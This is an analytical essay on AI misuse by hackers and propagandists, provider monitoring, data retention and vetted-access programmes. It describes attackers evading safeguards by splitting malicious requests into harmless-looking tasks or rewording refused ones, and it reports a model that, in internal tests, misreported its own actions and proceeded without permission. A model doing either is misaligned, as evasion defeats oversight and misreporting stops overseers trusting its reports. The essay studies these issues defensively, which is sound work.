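*Beyond Automation* (2026) uses a more realistic task. The researchers paired 40 people and randomly gave one of each pair access to a model. Each participant had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as they could in an identical test network. Experts rated the severity of the findings, which matters because a model can easily generate a long list of trivial ones. The participants with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent working without a person never gained a foothold on any internal machine, so human skill was still necessary for the deeper stages in this setting. That result might not hold for the different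 models that broke into UK AISI's network.

Evidence on how much models help skilled people comes mostly from competitions. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted up to 36 challenges. The teams with agents completed significantly more. But teams had registered in one category or the other, and people who know how to set up a hacking agent may well be better hackers to begin with, which the large number of teams doesn't correct for.

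The experiments suggest that models now help beginners a great deal with well-defined technical tasks, but that their help with a complete attack is less certain. Models probably help experts by letting them attack more targets at once. The 2026 cases also suggest this, and an eight-hour test on one network would tend to miss it.

### More propaganda, but not many more readers

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. It is easier to measure how much a model adds to the operators' output than how much it adds to their influence.

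*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025, PNAS Nexus) examines a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other sources. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

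Most readers would expect the increase in output. It is more useful to know that individual articles became neither less nor more persuasive, because faster production could easily have made them worse. The comparison covers a single site, whose operators may have changed other things at the same time, and the survey showed articles to people who might never have visited the site.

In most of the influence operations that providers have exposed, the main difficulty has been attracting readers. OpenAI's first report on the subject, published in May 2024, covered operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. AI had helped them produce more content with fewer errors, but they had gained no significant engagement from real people (Michigan Public, 2024). Two years later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about most of its nine cases. In one case, a French advertising company used Claude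 to run about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

Investigators rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic put the French network in Category Two because its content was on several platforms but had not spread beyond the network's own accounts. It gave the same rating to a Turkish company's platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. That platform managed about a thousand fake accounts. The operators' software recorded millions of views for one official, but it could also generate artificial views, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people watched.

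*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest case, a slightly more successful operation. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. The posts got few views, but related channels on the messaging service Telegram had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. ChatGPT contributed only a small part of it. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere.

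OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts that an operator generated in the same batch, whose views ranged from almost none to tens of thousands. Because the same model produced them all, OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write scripts for a local radio station's daily broadcasts, and rated the operation Category Four. Staff and contractors of Russian state media also used the model to edit copy. One of them used it to prepare captions and scripts for live television, at least one of which aired. The model saved these outlets staff time, but they already had an audience.

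### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

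In a 2025 study in Nature, Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

Shifts of that size would matter in a close election, but the researchers had recruited people who agreed to discuss politics with a machine. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to start such a conversation and stay in it. These experiments therefore measure how persuasive a model can be once it has an audience, which most of the operations described above never secured.

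Ordinary chatbots could help people who spread disinformation reach an audience, because many people already ask chatbots about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about current events in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a claim from a site that hardly anyone visits, so a network of 70 fake news sites might influence people who have never heard of them. NewsGuard deliberately asked about known falsehoods and posed some questions as a propagandist would, so its figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give false answers to ordinary questions about the news. The models have also changed since the tests.

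### Did attackers need AI?

Sceptics argue that attackers were never held back by a lack of what models provide. Criminals could already rent the tools they needed. For example, Microsoft describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails and could get round extra login checks. Propagandists already had cheap writers, and more text doesn't help if people don't see it or don't want it. Those who do want it may be looking for confirmation of their existing beliefs, and may not care whether the text is any better. On this view, a model saves attackers some time but doesn't change what they can achieve.

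The sceptical case still fitted much of what Google saw in early 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February (2026) reports productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. But productivity gains can be large enough to change who is able to attack. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) concludes that AI is lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities and shortening attacks. The activist who attacked 42 targets and got into 14 organisations is stronger evidence than these general statements, because an attack on that scale formerly needed a team. For malware and intrusion, the sceptical case was reasonable in 2024 and is much weaker now.

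The view that AI adds little new capability has held up better for disinformation than for malware. In May 2026, Google's analysts said that AI had not created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence operations, and that they had not found the material propagandists generated with Gemini in circulation. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly consistent with this. But running an operation now takes fewer people. One man in Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, generated at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 longer stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers. In a Central African case, the operator had the model write employment contracts and score the staff. This makes it cheaper to try many operations, and a few may find an audience.

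OpenAI's February report also describes a case in which losing access to a model apparently made little difference. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models run locally. An organisation of that size can easily replace a hosted model. The man in Bangladesh might find that harder, though OpenAI and Anthropic cannot tell what their banned users do next.

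Nearly all the case evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, which limits it. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it can't follow an influence operation's content once it leaves the platform. Company reports also miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a dramatic case can advertise both a model's abilities and its maker's vigilance. On the other hand, providers sometimes stop an influence operation before it finds an audience, so a low rating doesn't always mean that the operation would have failed. Estimates of harm to victims can be unreliable too. In one romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the criminals typed into ChatGPT as evidence that they took thousands of dollars a day.

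### A crime and a lawful opinion

The two harms also differ in law. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime almost everywhere. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to outlaw it, along with making or selling tools intended for the purpose. The treaty makes an exception for authorised testing, so an attack is usually unlawful because the system's owner hasn't agreed to it.

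A provider that blocks attacks on other people's systems rarely has to justify doing so, because hardly anyone claims a right to encrypt a hospital's files. The practical difficulty is telling criminals from security testers, and evidence of identity and of permission to test a system can help with that. It makes sense for providers to restrict the most dangerous abilities to people who can show a legitimate use for them, and to refer serious cases to the police.

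Much disinformation is lawful. Most democracies have no general ban on saying false things about politics, and the US constitution protects much false speech. An article that praises Russia and blames France for a country's problems is usually legal, and so is using a model to write it. Exceptions include defamation, fraud and, in some countries, false statements about how or when to vote. Some generated material is unlawful in many places whether or not anyone believes it is real, such as the sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

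The deception often lies outside the text. The French company's network invented authors and presented its sites as independent. Investigators noticed it when several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, a pattern that no single article would have revealed. A rule against fake identities, hidden sponsors and coordinated posting could have caught the network without anyone deciding whether the articles were true. Much of the evidence needed to enforce such a rule is on social media platforms, which can also remove the accounts that give an operation its reach.

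Providers can still refuse the worst requests. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, a label that might have put them in danger from the security forces. It also objected to a dossier on a Malaysian politician as defamatory. In both cases the operators changed the wording and carried on. As with phishing emails, a model strict enough to stop such operators completely would also refuse many honest users, in this case journalists and campaigners. Withdrawing a model for writing persuasive political text is therefore harder to justify than withdrawing one that can break into computers, even if the text does real harm.

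## What can a company see of misuse, and what does it do about it?

The provider of a hosted model receives every request in full, so it can often see an attack or a propaganda campaign while people are still preparing it. Users can also reveal who they are. Anthropic describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose staff hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through another country. The staff then told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what job they did.

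But the provider still has to find these conversations among billions of others. It does this in stages, starting with automated checks on everything and ending with people who study a few accounts closely.

### From one request to a pattern

A safety classifier checks each exchange as it happens, so it doesn't need stored data but may have little context to judge by. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts registered as 16 separate one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less reliable when the developer divided the project into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, shorter sessions.

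The provider needs logs to connect such tasks. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, and these can include the requests, the answers and the classifiers' results. Investigators can use logs to check what else a flagged account has done. They can also spot repeated attacks, such as a customer sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. That pattern is hard to explain innocently, even if each request looks like no more than an odd question.

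Nobody can read all the logs, so software has to look for patterns across them. Anthropic published an early design for such software, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few users, and staff browse the rest as a hierarchy of topics without opening the conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules by itself.

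Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it makes the design better suited to studying general use than to finding one careful attacker. Anthropic's newer system for business customers has a narrower purpose. It analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen customer credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

After banning an operation, Anthropic also records the operators' habits as a "behavioral signature", which it uses to detect new accounts with the same habits. Some habits are very distinctive. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts had a program that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, and a political operator in Kenya asked for tweets in batches of exactly 50.

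### A thousand accounts among a hundred million

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to malicious users. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 true alarms

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious. The detector wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand, but honest users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out 100,000 honest users to stop 900 malicious ones. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes instead would take one investigator about nine years.

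A second check with the same error rates helps enormously, provided it is independent of the first:

900 × 0.9 = 810 true alarms

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms

Now 89% of the flagged accounts are malicious, and one person could review them all in about a month. But 190 of the original 1,000 malicious accounts are missed, up from 100.

Independence here means that an honest user who sets off the first check is no more likely than any other honest user to set off the second. This is hard to achieve because two classifiers that read the same conversation will probably wrongly flag the same people, such as security testers and crime novelists. If the second check wrongly flags 5% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 5,000 honest users remain on the list and only about one flagged account in seven is malicious. Related checks may also both flag more of the malicious accounts,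 but that could add at most 90 to the 810.

The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as payment details or links to accounts the provider has already banned. An outside tip is even better. Suppose the bank from the earlier example complains about fraudulent letters, and this narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, including the fraud ring's 100. The original detector would then raise 90 true alarms and about one false one.

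### Investigators, bans and warnings

Some investigations start with outside tips. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner provided the lead on the radio scripts in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI provided the one on Kenya. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detection and investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

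Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company responds once it detects misuse. Investigators study the activity and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares what it has learned with governments and other companies when relevant.

Detecting misuse often requires human judgement, because an account can look harmless until someone connects it to others. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A classifier would have been right not to flag their conversation histories, which were relevant only because of the link to the ninth account.

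A ban takes effect quickly, but it doesn't undo help the model has already given. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform runs on local computers with local models, so the ban did not affect it. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts of a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided missiles, the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

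Companies also learn from investigations where their automated checks failed. In one of three linked cases involving Chinese security agencies, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic says it is using both failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

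The provider may also know about attacks that the victims haven't yet noticed. Anthropic notified organisations that GTG-1002 had targeted, and it worked with authorities and victims after the data thefts it connects with ShinyHunters. Companies are easier to warn than individuals. OpenAI estimates that the Cambodian network may have been in contact with hundreds of people, but a scammer's side of a chat might not include a target's real name or address.

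### What the published figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the second half of 2025. It had banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

The 11.4 million figure is not a count of malicious users, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve or for breaking its terms of service, and one person can have dozens of accounts. The study of cyberattackers covers only 832 accounts, which Anthropic describes as a subset of its bans. The number of people who did serious harm could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

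Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. Either Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or it reviewed appeals more generously. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate may be much higher because few banned users appealed.

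OpenAI counts networks instead, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can contain a handful of accounts or a very large number, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's.

The evidence on how long misuse takes to detect comes only from individual cases. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack others. The French company's fake news sites were publishing by 11 September 2025. That network lasted at least eleven weeks, because Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards.

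Anthropic calls this last disruption early because the sites had not yet built a real audience. That seems fair, since propaganda can take months to attract readers. But a break-in can be over in hours, so monitoring at this speed seldom protects the first victims of a campaign of break-ins, though it can protect later ones.

Some banned users come back. Anthropic expects the man in Bangladesh to open new accounts and has built detectors to catch them. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI's tip was about repeat offenders on its own platform, and Anthropic then found a related operation on Claude. Banning people from one company's model may just send them to another's.

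Anthropic's totals don't show how many bans were for malware, fraud or propaganda, how long the offenders had been active, or how many returned. Without the number who returned, an outsider can't tell whether 29 bans stopped 29 people or only delayed one person who kept opening new accounts. Providers also can't count the misuse they fail to notice, but they could estimate it by having testers pose as attackers on the live service and recording how many their monitors catch.

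### Privacy, and customers who want nothing stored

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal disputes and employers' secrets, and anything a provider stores can leak or end up with a government. A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and can demand data under national security law. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives.

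Data-protection law restricts monitoring but does not rule it out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a lawful basis for handling personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which can serve as a lawful basis. The legal arguments are therefore mainly about how much data a company keeps, how long it keeps them and who may read them.

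Government access is more contentious. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of people's conversations with chatbots would limit political freedom, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. They mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would exclude ordinary users from monitoring, but it would also have missed the Iranian malware developer, who used free accounts.

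Many businesses have a stronger protection called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither their requests nor the answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need it to meet their duties of confidentiality. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, but it has no record to compare with later exchanges.

Anthropic decided this was too risky for Fable 5. From the model's launch on 9 June 2026, it required every customer to accept 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that consumers noticed no change because the company already stored their conversations. By default, no employee could read business data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically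 deleted the data after 30 days unless the safety systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledged that the data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names Microsoft among the companies that reacted to the rule. Anthropic softened it less than three months after introducing it.

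The replacement, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses the logs there and sends any alarms to the business, whose staff investigate. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, no Anthropic employee needs to see the data.

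In August, OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. An important difference, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is that OpenAI itself receives a signal with the category and severity of each alarm and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff still can't read the conversation, though a customer who thinks the alarm is false can choose to share the relevant material. The exception is suspected images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero retention because US law requires it to report them.

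Whether alerting the customer is enough depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief is using a bank's stolen key, the bank will want to know and is in a good position to investigate. But the French advertising agency and the Turkish election company were misusing the model themselves, and an alarm sent only to them would have prompted them to be more careful. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which companies are eligible. OpenAI's signal covers such cases better, but its staff would have to act on an alarm they can't check, and the base-rate example shows how often an alarm can be wrong.

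OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its reviewers can then read the conversations that its classifiers flag. However, it must notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest businesses but also alerts a dishonest customer that its conversations may be read.

Anthropic's monitoring has a gap. Its new system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until it does, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page offers eligible businesses zero retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal applications. Classifiers still check this traffic in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. But Anthropic argued in June that the worst misuse only shows up across many stored requests, and it has temporarily given up storing these customers' requests.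 These businesses are probably among the least likely to attack anyone, but their credentials are still worth stealing, and Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

### Resellers and rivals

Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud company instead of directly from the provider. When they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Amazon or Google keeps the stored data. An offender who used both routes could leave part of the pattern in each place. The 30-day rule applies on every platform, so the records at least exist.

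Users may reach a model through an app built by another company. The provider then sees one customer with heavy traffic, and only the app's developer knows who is behind each request. OpenAI makes customers whose data it does not retain responsible for their own users' behaviour. This works only if the developer is able and willing to check what its users do.

Criminal resellers are a worse problem because they sell cheap access through stolen keys and replace each key when its credit runs out. The French-speaking activist also rotated requests among several stolen keys. Providers can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model and warn the key's owner, who can then replace the key. One criminal group got around this by leaving software on victims' computers that kept stealing their new credentials.

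Offenders also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Claude could not produce images, but the man in Bangladesh had it write descriptions of them, and Anthropic thinks he probably took these to another company's model.

The obvious remedy is for providers to share what they find. Anthropic published an identifier that tied the French company's 70 or so websites to a single hosting account, so other companies could find the rest of the network without seeing any conversations. But offenders can also learn from such public details what gave them away. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend coordinated channels for sensitive information about misuse.

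Antitrust law is another concern, because the leading providers are competitors. Discussing threats could lead to discussing prices or product plans, and a joint blacklist could look like an agreement to refuse certain customers. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They had technical data in mind, such as malware signatures, and the name of a banned customer is more sensitive. The Kenyan case suggests a sensible approach. OpenAI passed on a tip, and Anthropic ran its own investigation before deciding to ban the account.

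### What governments could collect

Companies can share information with each other and still leave the public and its regulators uninformed. Stein and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of data that governments could request, based on what has been useful in other regulated industries. These are the main items:

| Information | Possible use | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of use, by industry and region | Finding sectors that depend heavily on AI | Competitors could learn where demand is |
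| Purpose of requests, such as screening job applicants | Deciding which uses regulators should examine first | Commercially sensitive |
| Use of outside tools, such as a web browser | Judging how far models can act on their own | May reveal how a product works |
| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Studying failures of safeguards | Privacy risks, and volunteers may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | May discourage companies from looking, and may inform attackers |
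| Incidents that caused harm | Preventing the same failure from happening again | Costly to report, and hard to define |

Counts of closed accounts can be seriously misleading because a company that searches hard for misuse will report more of it than one that barely looks. A government that treated high numbers as a sign of a bad product would therefore reward negligence. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would look much worse than a competitor's few thousand, even though they might reflect better monitoring. The figures would be more useful if companies also had to report how they search for misuse and how often testers evade detection.

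Governments already collect some of this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, Anthropic must publish figures on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published in February, covers May to December 2025. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

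Stein and colleagues propose connecting such sources, which is harder than collecting them. They suggest extending the voluntary agreements under which government institutes test models before release, or passing laws that compel companies to provide specific data. Britain's statistics office already has such a power over businesses in general. But fraud victims can take months to realise that they have been cheated, and by then a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing left to match with the complaint. Keeping everyone's conversations for longer would solve that problem but reduce the privacy that the deletion rule protects.

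## Can powerful models be limited to trusted users?

Besides monitoring how people use a model, a provider can decide beforehand who gets access to it. OpenAI tried this in 2019, when its main worry was disinformation.

### The slow release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing, so it published only a small version, with 124 million weights instead of 1.5 billion. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release.

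The delay gave researchers time to study each version before the next one came out. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 for the next smaller version. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish, since the full model would add little to what people could already download. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

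That doesn't show that staging prevented misuse. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic, so propagandists may have had no use for it. OpenAI didn't fully control the delay either. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI also couldn't reverse any of the stages, because it was publishing the model's weights. Staging is more useful for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw access if a stage goes badly.

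### Ways to control access

The crudest method is regional blocking, in which the provider refuses accounts from certain countries based on internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details. Users can fake these, as the Iranian propagandists did with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Even when genuine, they show at best a user's location rather than nationality. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

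An identity check usually compares a government document with the person presenting it. This makes bans harder to evade, because a fraud ring that can open forty new accounts in a day would have more trouble getting forty passports. But a passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do, so programmes for vetted users also consider an applicant's job, employer or record.

Developers often give vetted users a separate version of a model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners.

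Anthropic routes risky requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Routing doesn't require the provider to know who its users are, and a false positive inconveniences a user less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. The system also tells users when it has blocked a request, which is fair to honest users but gives attackers feedback on their attempts.

### The programmes of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which at first gave only about 50 selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

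In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they can use the model to find flaws, write patches and simulate attacks. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use Anthropic's other models without some safeguards.

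Mythos 5 was released a week after the expansion and suspended three days later. On 26 June, the US government approved restoring access for a set of US organisations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, including foreign ones.

OpenAI relies more on identity checks and lets in many more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, set out plans to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals must pass a government ID check and other know-your-customer checks, similar to those at a bank. In return, OpenAI's existing models interfere less with their security work.

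Members who provide further proof that they defend computer systems can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse defensive security work less often. It can also analyse a program for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI may limit access for customers who have zero data retention or use the model through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

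Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to have a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one return to ordinary access. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 at first, a practice previously confined to special cyber models.

Google's Fairwind Program opened on 2 September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. The organisation may give access only to its own security teams and must track how they use it. These teams may simulate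 authorised attacks, take software apart and analyse malware, but may not share or resell access.

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, only trusted defenders could use it. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process and planned to give paying subscribers access next. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), the defenders got the model without its usual guardrails.

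Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had reached vetted defenders by 29 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Paying developers and businesses also had it by 10 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

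OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, 28 September) that the company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe. Vetting users would not have helped, because even a trustworthy hospital can't safely use a model that misreports its own actions. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead of releasing this one.

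### What defenders did with the extra time

The main argument for these programmes is that defenders can repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The update gives no total for the flaws repaired by all partners.

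Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and published more detailed figures for these.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
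| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, which made the model very useful. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. It was still early in the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before publishing a flaw, and some patches probably went uncounted. Anthropic also acknowledges that patching is a bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

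Outsiders can check little of this. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked for Glasswing's results in the public catalogue of known flaws. He could tie only one entry directly to the project, according to a summary on daily.dev. Forty entries credited Anthropic's researchers. The low count doesn't refute Anthropic's figures, because companies may keep flaws secret until they have fixed them, but it leaves the total of 10,000 resting mainly on the word of Anthropic and its partners.

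The length of the head start matters more than the number of flaws. Argon's 13-day head start was shorter than the average time Glasswing needed to get one serious open-source flaw patched. Large companies that repair their own code can do a lot in that time, but a volunteer with a queue of reports can't. Google's vetted defenders can still have an advantage after the public launch if they keep a version without guardrails. Even so, such a short delay looks more useful for testing the model on real customers than for securing the world's software.

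More widely available tools have also led to many repairs. Customers of Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to businesses generally, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical and high-severity flaws. These counts aren't directly comparable with Glasswing's, because Anthropic's 2,100 include less serious flaws and companies were mostly fixing their own code. Still, they suggest that the number of people who can write and install patches limits progress at least as much as access to the best model does. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

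### Rivals with the same abilities

A head start lasts only until somebody else offers a comparable model with fewer restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. At least one rival seems to have built one sooner. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos in tests of cyberattacks. Anthropic was already using GPT-5.5 for comparisons in June, less than three months after Glasswing began.

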